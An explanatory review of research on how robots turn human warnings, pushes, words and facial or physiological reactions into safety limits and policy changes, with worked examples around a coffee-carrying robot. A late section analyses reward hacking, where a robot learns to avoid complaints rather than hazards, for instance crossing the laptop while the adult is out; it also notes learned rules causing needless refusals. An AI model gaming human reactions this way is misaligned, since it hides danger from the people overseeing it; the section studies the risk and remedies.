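Lu and colleagues give a rule for choosing between asking and guessing. The robot estimates how much an answer would raise its chance of being right, multiplies this by the value of being right, and asks when the result is greater than the penalty for asking. In one of their trials, the two most likely bottles had probabilities of 0.54 and 0.41, so the robot asked. Across 24 trials, the robot planned the right action 20 times without questions and 22 times with them.

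Suppose the coffee robot thinks there is a 40% chance that the warning was about the laptop, 30% that it was about the child, 20% the robot's speed and 10% the mug. If it guesses the laptop, it has a 40% chance of being right. If it first asks "Is it because of the laptop?" and hears "yes", it knows the cause. If it hears "no", its best guess is the child, which has a 50% chance of being right. Asking this question therefore raises its overall chance of being right to 70%. Asking "Is it because of where I was going?" would raise it only to 60%, because a "yes" would leave both the laptop and the child as possible causes, and a "no" would leave both the speed and the mug.

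The rule by Lu and colleagues gives a wrong guess a value of zero, but after a warning a wrong guess could injure someone, so the robot has more reason to ask. Before it asks, it can take precautions that make sense under all four meanings, such as slowing down, keeping the mug level and moving it away from the laptop and the child. It can ask once the adult has dealt with any emergency. If nobody is free to answer, the robot can keep to all four precautions until someone is.

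### When observers disagree

So far, the person giving the warning has been right. *Morphology dictates a robot's ability to ground crowd-proposed language* (Mahoor, Felag and Bongard, 2017) begins with a case in which a robot learns the wrong lesson from a justified complaint. The robot breaks down a jammed door to fetch a book, and its owners reprogram it to avoid breaking doors. When they later send it for life-saving medicine, it returns without any because another door is jammed.

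The researchers therefore define a safe robot as one that can accurately predict how people will judge an action before taking it. Such a robot would foresee that people would object to it breaking a door for a book but not for the medicine. Mahoor and colleagues add that this ability is necessary but not sufficient. A robot that predicts people will disapprove if it takes an action "could still choose to do so", so something else has to connect the prediction to the robot's behaviour.

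To test the idea, they streamed simulated robots on the video site Twitch for 31 days. The 550 users typed commands and voted on whether each robot had obeyed, casting 12,247 votes. The researchers then trained a separate model for each of eight body types to predict the votes from the robot's movements, using only the commands "move" and "stop". For seven of the eight, the models did better than models tested on shuffled votes, though their errors were still fairly large. The votes were about robot errors, and the simulated robots could not hurt anybody.

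Viewers did not always agree. When a robot responded to "run", one viewer voted no because the robot was only walking, and another voted yes and wrote "thats how i run". The researchers scored each attempt by subtracting the "no" votes from the "yes" votes and dividing by the total. But they trained and tested the models only on attempts that scored +1 or −1, where all the votes agreed. The study therefore does not show how well a robot could predict the overall vote when viewers disagree.

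Averaging is also a poor way to handle warnings, because the one person who objects may be the only one who can see the danger. If nine people see nothing wrong and one objects after seeing a baby crawl out from behind the sofa, the score is (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8, which looks like strong approval.

### Whom should the robot believe?

A robot can respond to a doubtful warning without learning from it. Suppose a nervous guest is right about danger only one time in ten. If each stop takes a minute, the robot loses ten minutes to prevent one accident, which is worthwhile if the accident is a burn. But if the robot also stored a permanent rule after each warning, nine of its ten new rules would be wrong. It therefore makes sense for the robot to stop for almost anyone, as a crane operator must, but to learn from far fewer people.

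Matthias Scheutz's laboratory at Tufts University gives people different levels of access to its robots. In Tufts Now's *Building in Guardrails on Robots and AI*, Scheutz explains that a robot will accept new facts from a trusted person but not from others. This would stop a malicious visitor from teaching a home robot that the medicine cupboard is dangerous or that a hot pan is cold.

It would also limit what children can teach. A small child's scream is a good reason to stop, but the child may be playing, and a family would be unwise to let a three-year-old set the robot's rules. However, the child may be the person in danger and the only witness. As a compromise, the robot could stop, record what happened and ask a trusted adult about it later.

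Trusted adults can also be wrong or disagree with each other. If one parent shouts "stop!" and the other says "it's fine, keep going", the robot can stop while they sort it out, since pausing with the mug held level does little harm. But stopping is not always the cautious choice, as in the medicine errand.

A parent in a hurry might also order the robot to do something dangerous. Scheutz has patented a system that could stop the robot from obeying. The system copies the robot's software and tests the copy's behaviour in simulation against a set of norms, or shared rules about acceptable behaviour. If the copy fails, the system can override the robot's planned action or even shut the robot down.

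Such a check can catch only what its norms and simulation include. Scheutz proposes starting with laws and broad principles, such as not killing or stealing, and adding local norms later. In a home, some local norms would come from warnings. If a trusted parent's mistaken warning became a norm, the robot might later refuse a safe request, such as bringing an inhaler to a child's bed.

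## How can a warning become a lasting safety limit?

Once a robot has interpreted a warning and judged it reliable, it can store the result as a safety constraint. The robot still tries to deliver the coffee, but it must do so without carrying the mug over the laptop. Adding a constraint is quicker than retraining the policy or the reward function, and the result is often easy to inspect, because an engineer can look at a forbidden area on a map.

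Researchers have tested the idea mostly with calm instructions and hand corrections. No one in the experiments below warned a robot that was about to hurt them.

### Zones on a shared table

In *Learning Spatial Representation for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration in Joint Manual Tasks*, Zamani, Beik Mohammadi and colleagues (2018) describe a robot arm that helps a person with a tangram puzzle by fetching pieces from the far side of the table. The person wants the arm to stay out of the way. To mark a zone, the person traces it on the table with an index finger and states its purpose, for example by saying "please do not enter this area".

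A ceiling camera tracks the hand by its colour and finds the fingertip. The system converts the spoken instruction to a value between 0 (no restriction) and 1 (fully restricted) and assigns it to the area the fingertip traces. The motion planner then treats a restricted zone as a solid object and steers the arm around it.

A person can also object while the arm is moving. If they say "Not there!" without a gesture, the system marks the arm's current position as the problem. This very simple form of credit assignment ignores reaction time. If the person takes three quarters of a second to react, an arm moving at half a metre per second will be almost 40 cm past the place they objected to.

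Some of the zones are flexible. If the arm cannot do its job without breaking a limit, the system relaxes the most weakly worded limits first, so it relaxes "if possible try to stay away" before "absolutely do not touch". This keeps the arm useful, but a limit that the robot may give up is not strictly a safety constraint. Protection also depends on phrasing, and a polite guest may word a serious warning mildly.

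The researchers demonstrated the system in ordinary cooperation that involved no robot error or unsafe event, and they reported no safety measurements. In *Progress Report*, Zamani, Magg and colleagues described plans to extend the system to a small kitchen.

Other researchers had already made such limits last from one trip to the next. *A Framework for Interactive Teaching of Virtual Borders to Mobile Robots* (2017) describes borders that a user teaches to a robot and that the robot respects in later navigation tasks. In *This Far, No Further* (2017), the user draws the border with a laser pointer, which the researchers considered more accurate than gestures. This method suits someone who wants to keep a robot vacuum cleaner off a carpet, but someone who has just seen hot coffee tilt towards a child has no time to fetch a laser pointer.

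### From a spoken remark to a forbidden area

Santos and colleagues removed the need to draw anything. The person describes the hazard, and a wheeled robot finds it with its own camera. The system works in six steps:

1. The robot maps the walls and furniture. These make up its initial failure set, which contains every state the robot must avoid.
2. A person adds a limit in words, such as "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape".
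3. A vision-language model called OWLv2 receives the current camera image and everything the person has said so far. It draws a box around whatever matches the words.
4. The camera also measures distance, so the system can project the box onto the floor. It leaves out anything too far away, because it could mistake distant open floor for part of the hazard.
5. The system adds the projected area to the failure set.
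6. It recalculates a safety controller, which overrides the robot's ordinary planner when the robot is at risk of entering the failure set.

Step 5 adds areas but never removes them. This makes the limit last, but works poorly for temporary hazards. After someone mopped up a coffee spill, the robot would keep avoiding the clean floor. If someone moved a laptop, the robot could find it again, because it checks new images against all earlier instructions, but it would also keep avoiding the spot where the laptop used to be.

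The system uses words alone, so it cannot follow a pointing finger. The system by Lu and colleagues can, but it treats whatever the person points at as something for the robot to act on rather than avoid.

### When it is already too late to stop

A robot must start to brake or turn before it reaches the edge of a forbidden area, because both take room. From some states outside the area, the robot will enter it no matter what it does. Engineers call the set of all such states, together with the forbidden area, the backward reachable tube.

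To calculate it, they start with a margin g(s) for each state s. The margin is positive where the robot may be and negative where it may not. In a simple case, it is the distance to the edge of the forbidden area. The value of a state is the smallest margin the robot will ever have from then on, if it acts as well as it can:

V(s) = max over the robot's possible actions of [min over all future times of g]

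If V(s) is negative, even the best possible driving takes the robot into the forbidden area. The safety controller does not interfere with the planner while V is well above zero, and takes over when V approaches zero.

Suppose the coffee robot is driving at speed v straight towards a forbidden area that begins d metres ahead, and it can brake at a metres per second squared. It needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, so:

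V(d, v) = d − v²/(2a)

At 1 m/s, with braking of 1 m/s², the robot needs half a metre. If the area begins 0.8 metres ahead, V is 0.3 and the planner can carry on. If it begins 0.4 metres ahead, V is −0.1. The robot still has 40 cm of clear floor in front of it, but it will run 10 cm into the area even if it brakes at once. The distance depends heavily on the circumstances:

| Situation | Speed | Braking | Distance needed to stop |
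|---|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | 1 m/s | 1 m/s² | 0.5 m |
| Twice as fast | 2 m/s | 1 m/s² | 2 m |
| Gentle braking, to keep the coffee in the mug | 1 m/s | 0.5 m/s² | 1 m |
| Slippery floor that may cut braking by a fifth | 1 m/s | 0.8 m/s² | 0.63 m |

The last row is similar to how Santos and colleagues handle uncertainty. They assume that a disturbance, such as tyre friction missing from the model, always pushes the robot in the worst direction. If the real disturbance is no larger than assumed and the rest of the model is right, a robot that starts outside the tube can always stay outside it.

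Their robot can also turn, so its state includes its position on the floor and its heading, and a computer has to work out V numerically. A new rug or spill usually changes V only nearby, so the system corrects the previous answer, which is much faster than starting again.

### Results at home and behind caution tape

Santos and colleagues tested the system in two simulated homes. One had an exercise corner that the robot had to avoid, and the other had an expensive rug in a hallway. They compared four versions of the robot, which had spoken limits only, the safety controller only, both, or neither. Only the version with both stayed within every limit.

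The most informative comparison is with the version that had spoken limits but no safety controller. It located hazards in the same way, but its planner assigned a heavy penalty to entering them. It crashed in the exercise room, and in the hallway it slowed down and then drove over the rug. A different planner might have done better, but the result supports using a separate constraint rather than a penalty that the planner trades off against other goals.

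The full system also worked on a small real robot that had to go around an area marked with caution tape. The trip took 26 seconds, compared with 18 for a robot that drove through the tape. The safety controller controlled the robot for 29% of the real trip and 62% of the trip past the simulated rug.

The system was less reliable when the wording was vague. The robot marked an area 83% as large as the true one when the researchers named the "floormat and weights", but an area four times too large, covering most of the room, when they named the "exercise station". The area it marked for the rug stayed about the right size however they described it. But a person who shouts "careful!" names no object, so the robot would have nothing to search for.

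Instructions could also come too late. In the exercise room, recalculating the safety controller took about three seconds. The researchers gave the instruction 6, 9 or 12 seconds into the trip. At 12 seconds, the robot could no longer stay entirely clear of the area and could only leave it as fast as possible. At its top speed of 1 m/s, the simulated robot could travel three metres during the calculation, six times the normal stopping distance in the braking example.

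A robot that can stand still should therefore stop when it hears a warning and calculate afterwards. The real robot could stop, but the simulated one could not because its speed never fell below 0.1 m/s.

All the instructions were set phrases, and in most tests the robot received them before it started moving. The study therefore tested whether a robot can obey a new rule about a place when no robot error or unsafe event had prompted the rule.

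### Limits on speed and clearance

*From Words to Safety* describes a robot that accepts limits on its speed and on how close it may come to something, as well as forbidden areas. GPT-4o fills in a short form that records the type of limit, the object, the clearance and the maximum speeds. "Move slowly near the sofa" becomes a lower top speed within a certain distance of the sofa. The model filled in the form correctly in 52 of 60 attempts and asked for clarification in the other eight.

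The researchers compared this robot with one that located hazards using Santos and colleagues' method, but with a different safety controller. In simulations with hazards such as rugs, clothes and a swimming pool, the new robot stayed within the limit in every run and the older design did so in 70%. The older design draws a box around each object, whereas the new one traces the object's outline. The boxes covered such large areas that the older design ran out of time in 45% of runs, compared with 5% for the new one. In a real office, where the instruction was not to go under a standing desk, the older design again marked too large an area and never reached its goal.

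Two of the test instructions resembled ordinary warnings. One told the robot to be extra careful near stairs. The other mentioned only that fruit can fall from trees, so the language model had to infer what the robot should do. In the ten runs with these two instructions, the robot always stayed within the limit, but it reached its goal in only six.

The new robot also avoids the three-second recalculation. At each moment its controller simulates a sample of short manoeuvres and looks for one that stays clear of every limit, which takes 2 to 10 milliseconds. However, this method loses the formal guarantee, because it checks only some manoeuvres and only a short time ahead.

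### Learning a limit from pushes

Some limits are hard to describe. Few people could say how far a robot may tilt a watering pot at each point of its path, but many could push the arm in the right direction. In *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use such corrections to teach a robot a safety constraint. In model predictive control (MPC), a robot plans a short way ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again.

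People corrected simulated robots by pressing keys and a real arm by pushing it by hand, so none of the corrections were spoken or gestured. The method uses only the direction of a correction, so pushing harder in the same direction makes no difference.

The constraint is a weighted sum of features of the planned motion, and the robot must keep it at or below zero:

g(motion) = φ₀ + θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θᵣφᵣ ≤ 0

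The researchers choose the features φ, and the robot has to learn the r weights θ. It begins with a range of possible values for every weight. Each correction then rules out some combinations, on two assumptions about people:

- **People push towards something better.** On average, a correction improves the motion, taking both the task and its safety into account. The robot discards any weights that would make the push a change for the worse.
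- **People push in time.** They correct the robot while its plan is still within the limit they have in mind. The robot discards any weights that would make the plan unsafe already.

As a simplified example, suppose the only unknown is how far the adult wants the mug from the laptop, somewhere between 0 and 80 cm. The robot tries the middle value, 40 cm. The adult pushes the mug further away, so the robot rules out everything below 40 cm and tries 60. The adult nudges it back a little, so the robot rules out everything above 60 cm. The two pushes have narrowed the range from 80 cm to 20 cm, and the robot tries 50 next.

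In the same example, if the adult would have been happy with 30 cm and the first push was an accident, the robot has permanently ruled out the right distance. Later corrections can bring it no closer than 40 cm.

The real method works with many weights at once and each time tries a point near the centre of the remaining possibilities. Xie and colleagues prove that each correction then removes at least 1/r of the remaining volume, where r is the number of weights. With two weights, that is at least half, so ten corrections reduce the volume to less than a thousandth of its original size. With 20 weights, the guaranteed reduction is only 5% per correction, and reaching the same point could take 135 corrections. In a simulation with two weights, the method needed about 12 corrections on average, while a method that used each correction's strength as well as its direction needed about 240.

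The method is guaranteed to succeed only if people's corrections are right on average, the chosen features can express the true limit, and the starting ranges include the right weights. If the ranges exclude those weights, the robot's estimates drift to the edge of the ranges, and the system can report that it has failed. The proof sets a maximum on the number of corrections people have to give, but not on the number of accidents. The robot may cross the limit while it is still learning, so the method includes an emergency stop.

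Fifteen people tried the method. In one computer game they taught a drone to fly through a gate, and in another they taught a robot arm to reach through a slot. They succeeded in 89% of attempts at each game, with about 16 corrections per success. They then taught a real arm to pour water from a pot into a sink while moving past it, and succeeded in 84% of attempts with about seven corrections. The researchers sealed the pot's nozzle during teaching, and spilled water would have been a robot error but not an unsafe event.

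Wrong corrections caused most of the failures. In one attempt, a participant told the drone to go up when it should have gone down, and could not undo the mistake. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) confirms that methods of this type are highly vulnerable to false feedback. It proposes a more robust version, but that version learns a reward function rather than a safety constraint.

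Even the successful drones learned only part of the limit. All their targets were above the gate, so they kept approaching its top edge, and people corrected them there. The learned boundary matched the top of the gate but not the bottom. A drone with that boundary would probably crash if its next target were lower. Similarly, a coffee robot that always comes from the kitchen might learn to avoid only the side of the laptop facing the kitchen.

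### One controller for many limits

Since 2025, researchers have tried to train a single safety controller that can accept new limits without recalculation. These controllers learn to approximate the value function V from camera images, so they can handle hazards that are hard to draw on a floor plan, such as a toppling stack.

In *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025), the user shows the robot a picture of the outcome to avoid, and the controller keeps the scene from becoming too similar to it. In the main test, a person steered a real arm that swept chocolates across a table, and the picture showed chocolates in a place that had to stay clear. The researchers replayed 30 sweeps that headed for such places, and the chocolates came too close less than 2% of the time.

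This method might suit a robot that has just received a warning, because the robot could use the image its camera recorded at that moment. Nobody has tested this use, and the robot would still have to pick the right image and work out which part of it mattered. The method also works only with pictures similar to those in its training data.

The system has a statistical guarantee that it will recognise at least 90% of the situations that count as the same failure. The researchers used 4,000 labelled images to set how similar a situation must be to a failure to meet that target. The guarantee does not cover the learned controller, which they tested in a simulation with a small car. They chose 250 starting points from which the car could stay safe, and the controller kept it safe from 92% of them.

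Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, use words in place of a picture, for example "avoid the wine bottle". They tested simulated arms that hit the objects they were supposed to avoid in most runs if nothing intervened:

| Task | Collisions without the controller | Collisions with it | Task success without it | Task success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
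| Moving a block | 76% | 46% | 100% | 40% |
| Wiping a table | 84% | 72% | 62% | 6% |

The controller did respond to the words. In a separate test of block moving, the arm touched objects named in the instruction in 26% of runs and unnamed objects in 74%. But with objects the controller had not seen in training, collisions with the named object doubled to 52%. Poor vision explains only part of the problem, because the block-moving arm collided just as often when the controller received the exact position of every object.

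Tabbara and colleagues also gave the arm a mistaken instruction, telling it to pick up a cube of a certain colour when the scene contained only cylinders in the relevant colours. The arm still took the blocks in the right order 64% of the time, apparently by relying on the colour. This ability is useful because frightened people often use the wrong word, but they leave open whether a robot should guess in such cases or refuse to act.

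### When the limit blocks the usual route

The drop in task success shows a drawback of adding a constraint without changing the policy. A policy trained on demonstrations can continue a task from situations like those in the demonstrations. When a safety controller pushes the arm off its usual path, the arm may end up in a position unlike any of these, and the policy may be unable to finish the task from there.

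*Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) discusses two remedies. A safety controller can slow the arm down without moving it off its path, which keeps the situation familiar but doesn't help if the path leads over the laptop. Engineers can also train the policy on demonstrations that reach the same goal by different routes, so that it can continue wherever the controller sends it. This training has to come before the warning, because the robot must already have learned another way to deliver the coffee when someone forbids the usual one.

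### A guarantee about the wrong hazard

A formal guarantee covers only the hazard the robot has identified. Suppose the adult says "keep away from the computer", and the vision-language model marks a black folder next to the laptop instead of the laptop itself. The safety controller will then reliably protect the folder, but the planner may still take the coffee over the laptop.

Improving the controller does little to fix errors in identifying the hazard. If the robot identifies the right hazard 90% of the time and its controller works 99% of the time, it respects about 89% of warnings. A perfect controller would raise that to 90%, while identifying the right hazard 95% of the time would raise it to about 94% with the original controller.

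Tabbara and colleagues tested how well eleven current vision-language models recognise that a limit has been broken, using 500 images from simulated tasks. In half of the images, the robot had knocked, moved or spilled a named object. The best model overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 56% of the violations and 95% of the acceptable scenes. Several models labelled almost everything acceptable. Another recognised 86% of the violations but wrongly flagged 64% of the acceptable scenes. The researchers concluded that these models were not reliable enough to define what a safety controller should prevent, though newer models may do better.

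In simulation, the robot in *From Words to Safety* was good at finding a rug that someone had just mentioned, which is a different task from recognising damage in a single image. However, its simulated cameras had no noise. The researchers say that missed objects, ambiguous instructions and errors in the robot's estimate of its own position could lead it to adopt a wrong limit.

One response is to make the robot account for its own uncertainty. *CoSMO* (2026) describes a system that gives each part of the map a set of possible labels, large enough to include the right one in a chosen share of cases, and uses these sets to adjust the robot's distance from obstacles. With a target of 90%, the sets included the right label in 90.73% of cases during a long run on a real four-legged robot. Knowing the error rate is useful, but it is an average over everything the robot sees. A robot could reach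 90% by labelling chairs and tables correctly and still miss a coffee spill that someone warned it about.

A robot can also look for hazards itself, so that it depends less on understanding each warning. CORE, the system for four-legged robots mentioned earlier, looks for places the robot should not enter. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) gives the example of a line of traffic cones, which closes off an area even though a robot could easily pass between them. The researchers compare CORE with a version that is given the correct limits in words, which is roughly what a perfect human warning would provide.

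Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety*, do the same for robot arms. A vision-language model first checks whether a task could cause irreversible harm and, if so, refuses it. Otherwise, it lists pairs of objects that are dangerous together and the relative positions they must avoid. The system turns each pair into a three-dimensional risk region and bends the arm's path around it.

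A limit on a pair of objects fits the coffee example better than a forbidden area of floor, because the limit applies only while the robot is carrying the coffee and can follow the laptop if someone moves it. The system identifies these pairs from the scene and the task. A person's warning could add a pair that the model missed, if the robot worked out which pair the person meant.

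## Can corrections change how the robot behaves in general?

A safety constraint keeps the coffee away from the laptop but doesn't change the rest of the robot's behaviour. The policy may still direct the robot towards the laptop on every trip, so the safety controller has to push the robot away each time. If a correction changes the policy or the reward function instead, the robot may choose a better route by itself, even in a room where nobody has marked a forbidden area.

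Researchers have tested such methods on ordinary robot errors, simulated crashes and staged collisions with household objects. None of the experiments below tested a person's warning about a robot that could hurt someone.

### Retraining on what the robot should have done

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction*, describe OLAF, a system that turns corrections into changes to a robot's policy. Earlier robots could follow a correction such as "move left" while they were working, but they kept nothing from it and repeated the error next time. OLAF works in five steps:

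1. The robot attempts a task, such as putting a can of tomato sauce in a basket. A person watches, presses a stop button if the attempt is going wrong, and types what the robot should have done.
2. The system selects the last part of the recording before the stop. People usually take one to two seconds to notice a problem and react, so the mistake probably lies there.
3. GPT-4 receives the positions of the robot and the objects, the correction, and a list of small movements, such as left, right, up or down. It picks the movement that best fits the correction.
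4. The system adds this movement to what the robot did throughout the selected part. If the robot went right and the person said it should have gone left, the altered recording shifts its movements to the left.
5. The system retrains the policy to imitate the altered recordings and the original demonstrations.

Retraining can teach the robot to approach the can wherever it is, because training links the movement to what the cameras saw. Storing the person's words is less useful, because "Move to the left" helps only when the can is on the left.

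The researchers tested OLAF on four simulated tasks, with 50 demonstrations and 100 supervised attempts for each. A computer science student with no experience of robotics typed the corrections. The robot's errors were ordinary failures to complete a task and endangered nobody. The table compares success rates after four kinds of retraining:

| Task | Recordings left unaltered | Altered without the person's words | Altered using short remarks | Altered using detailed remarks |
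|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a can | 73.6% | 81.3% | 82.6% | 84.6% |
| Threading | 53.3% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 60.5% |
| Putting a nut on a rod | 41.0% | 44.0% | 48.7% | 59.0% |
| Using a coffee machine | 16.0% | 45.3% | 47.3% | 51.0% |
| Average | 46.0% | 55.4% | 57.4% | 63.8% |

Liu and colleagues report an average improvement of 17.8% from typed corrections alone, and 20.0% when they include the tests on a real arm. The first figure is in percentage points (63.8 − 46.0), so the second presumably is too. Both figures compare OLAF with a policy retrained on recordings that still contain the mistakes, so they don't measure how much the robot improved after the corrections.

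More than half of the 17.8 points came without the person's words. In that version, GPT-4 was given the task, where everything was and when the person had stopped the robot, which was often enough for it to find a better movement. Short remarks such as "Move closer to the cup" added only two points. A cry of "careful!" contains less information than such a remark, so its main value to a system like OLAF might be its timing. But GPT-4 could choose a better movement because it had been given the goal of the task, and someone would have to tell it that a family's rug was precious.

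On the real arm, the person could also take over the controls in both the OLAF and comparison conditions. OLAF raised the success rate from 35% to 74% on one task and from 53% to 71% on another. Each rate comes from 34 trials, so the second improvement could be due to chance.

The comparison policy learned to repeat some of the robot's recorded mistakes. If the recordings showed the robot dropping an object and the person then fixing the problem, the policy learned to drop the object too. A coffee robot trained on unaltered recordings of its near misses might learn to swing the mug towards the child and then pull it back.

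OLAF reduces this risk only for mistakes that someone stops in time. It counts uncorrected behaviour as good, including everything up to a second or two before the correction. If the adult notices the coffee late, OLAF will train the robot to repeat the dangerous approach.

### Changing what the robot treats as important

OLAF changes the robot's movements without recording why they were wrong. FLEX, a system from MIT and New York University, changes the reward function, which it builds from weighted features such as distance from a laptop. If no feature mentions the laptop, changing the weights cannot teach the robot to avoid it. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes how FLEX uses a language model, GPT-4o, to edit the list of features in three ways:

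- Add a missing feature. After "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the robot starts to measure its distance from the laptop.
- Generalise a feature that is too specific. Distance from the laptop becomes distance from any electronic device.
- Remove a feature that doesn't matter, such as distance from a wooden bowl.

The language model also writes the code that calculates each new feature. FLEX uses the remark only to identify which features matter, not how much they matter, so the robot then needs demonstrations of the right behaviour to set the weights. For example, if someone says "stay even further away from the laptop", FLEX does not use the words "even further". A shouted warning does not give the robot a demonstration.

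FLEX generalises using properties that the researchers have listed for each object. In one example, they list the laptop as rectangular, metal and electronic, the phone as metal and electronic, and the bowl as wooden. A robot that learned to avoid metal would behave correctly in that scene, but it might later refuse to bring a metal teaspoon.

The researchers first tested FLEX in small simulated worlds with hazards such as a hot stove or lava. They scored each robot from 0 for the worst possible behaviour to 1 for the best. FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00 in seven scenarios, while a method that could only add features scored between 0.59 and 1.00.

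The individual edits were less reliable. In 105 separate trials of each type of edit, FLEX made errors 8.6% of the time when adding, 5.7% when generalising and 3.8% when removing. If these errors were independent, at least one of the three edits would be wrong in about 17% of corrections. The high scores suggest that many of these errors do little harm, but each score comes from only five random layouts.

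Twelve people then corrected a simulated arm that carried coffee past electronics, a lit candle past paper or a bowling ball past fragile objects. They typed their corrections, so the study did not test speech. The researchers had decided beforehand what the robot should avoid, and they showed participants the robot's path next to the correct one. The participants were therefore describing a visible difference and had no reason to be alarmed. When the researchers combined these corrections with expert demonstrations on a real arm, FLEX learned the intended reward function by the fifth correction.

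FLEX works well for widely shared preferences, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, but the researchers say it fails for personal or counterintuitive ones. This is a serious limitation for a household robot, which most needs its family to teach it those preferences.

### Turning facial reactions into reward

OLAF and FLEX need someone to put the correction into words. EMPATHIC, Cui and colleagues' system, instead estimates reward from people's faces. In its main training task, 17 people watched a simulated taxi that gained 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The researchers told them only that their reactions were being recorded for research, so nobody was deliberately teaching the system.

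Before relying on a neural network, the six researchers tried to rank the game's three objects by value themselves. They watched the observers' faces alongside a version of the game that hid what each object was. On average, they put about 60% of the pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Only one of the six did clearly better than chance.

The network worked well enough to guide the taxi program's learning in real time. Three objects can be ranked in six ways, and the program began by treating all six as equally likely. After each event, it used the observer's reaction and Bayes' rule to update the probabilities, then drove according to the most likely ranking. In tests with ten new people, the program did better than one that moved at random in nine of the ten sessions, and in seven sessions it ended up favouring a ranking that led to the best behaviour.

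Random driving is easy to beat, and there were only six possible rankings to choose from. A coffee robot would have to consider many more explanations for a frown, so it would need to see many more frowns to choose between them.

The same network also helped judge a robot that sorted cans for recycling. When the researchers averaged 14 people's reactions to eight recorded attempts, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.70 with the correct ranking, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. All the observers gave the robot their full attention, which people at home may not do, and a household has fewer people to average over.

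Later researchers have used electroencephalography (EEG) instead of facial expressions. EEG measures brain activity through electrodes on the scalp, and can detect the signal the brain produces when a person notices a robot's mistake. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) used these signals as rewards to train a simulated arm to move objects past obstacles. The arm did significantly better than one trained with only occasional rewards, and about as well as one trained with frequent rewards designed by engineers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025), which uses the same approach, the arm kept a safer distance from obstacles. Because the method requires wearing electrodes, few parents would use it while cooking.

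### Learning from a driver's pulse

*Visceral Machines* (McDuff and Kapoor, 2018) used people's involuntary reaction to danger. When people are frightened, their bodies divert blood away from the skin, and the pulse wave in a fingertip becomes smaller. Four licensed drivers each spent about 20 minutes steering a car through a simulated maze while a sensor measured this wave. In one recording, the wave shrank before the car hit a wall, so it gave some advance notice of the collision.

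A neural network learned to predict the size of the pulse wave from the driver's view of the road. It predicted more stress near walls and in tight turns. The researchers then trained a second program to drive, using the reward

r̂ = λr + (1 − λ)r̃

where r is the reward for the task, such as going fast, and r̃ is the predicted size of the pulse wave, which is higher when a driver would be calm. The weight λ runs from 0, where only calm counts, to 1, where only the task counts.

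A weight of about 0.25 worked best. The program learned faster than one with only the task reward, and it began avoiding collisions sooner. At very low weights, it stayed safe by hardly moving. The researchers also tried replacing the predicted pulse with a simple reward for keeping away from walls, which worked less well. They think the network had also learned to detect other dangers, such as turning at high speed.

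This experiment comes close to what a robot would need in the living room, because an unintended reaction to danger led to safer behaviour later. But the crashes were simulated, so the drivers were at no physical risk. The drivers also wore a sensor on one finger and reacted to their own driving, whereas a bystander would gasp at something a robot did.

### Avoiding the complaint instead of the hazard

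A robot that gets more reward when people are calm may find ways to keep them calm without removing the danger. McDuff and Kapoor's formula shows how this could happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coffee robot measures calm from the adult's actual reactions and counts an empty room as perfectly calm:

| What the robot does | Task (r) | Calm (r̃) | Total if λ = 0 | Total if λ = 0.25 | Total if λ = 0.9 |
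|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Takes the detour | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Crosses the laptop in front of the adult | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Crosses the laptop when the adult is out | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the adult is always present, the robot takes the detour for any weight λ between about 0.11 and 0.78. But if the robot can wait until the adult leaves, crossing the laptop scores at least as well as any other option at every λ, because the laptop affects the score only through the adult's reactions.

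The robot could learn this without understanding deception. Trial and error would favour any behaviour that drew fewer complaints, such as approaching people from behind or moving while the vacuum cleaner was on. It could even favour repeating a hazardous action until the family stopped reacting.

No known robot experiment has tested for this behaviour, and the nearest evidence comes from chatbots. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) describes attempts to improve a chatbot using signals that users had not meant as feedback. Several of these signals improved its messages overall. But when the researchers favoured messages that were likely to get a reply, the chatbot became unfriendly more often, possibly because provoked users are more likely to answer. When they favoured messages that led to positive or joyful replies, it became unfriendly less often. This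 is mildly reassuring, because a robot that seeks calm is more like the chatbot trained on positive replies. However, a robot could also avoid warnings by waiting until its user leaves the room, which a chatbot cannot do.

One remedy is to predict people's reactions from the scene, as McDuff and Kapoor did, instead of measuring them during each trip. If the network has learned that coffee above a laptop alarms people, it will predict alarm whether or not anyone is at home. The last row of the table would have the same scores as the one above it, and at a weight of 0.25 the robot would take the detour. This works only while the predictions stay accurate. If the robot kept training the network on trips through an empty house, where nobody reacts, the network could gradually stop predicting alarm.

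Cui and colleagues offer a second remedy in how they define the problem. The robot aims to maximise the reward the person has in mind, and treats a reaction only as evidence about that reward. Their definition also includes anything that affects whether a person reacts, so a robot that followed it fully would expect no reaction when nobody was there and learn nothing from the silence. But their working system didn't have to deal with absent people, because its observers were always watching.

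Combining reactions with deliberate feedback could also help, since a family could tell the robot about damage that nobody saw happen. The 2024 survey *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* found that systems rarely combine the two.

People may also change their reactions once they know that a robot learns from them. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) reports that users of recommendation systems now deliberately change what they used to do without thinking, to influence what they see. Cui and colleagues warn that people could manipulate a robot in the same way, which could harm others in places such as busy hospitals. For example, a teenager at home might learn to gasp loudly to keep the robot out of the bedroom.

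### Asking before anything goes wrong

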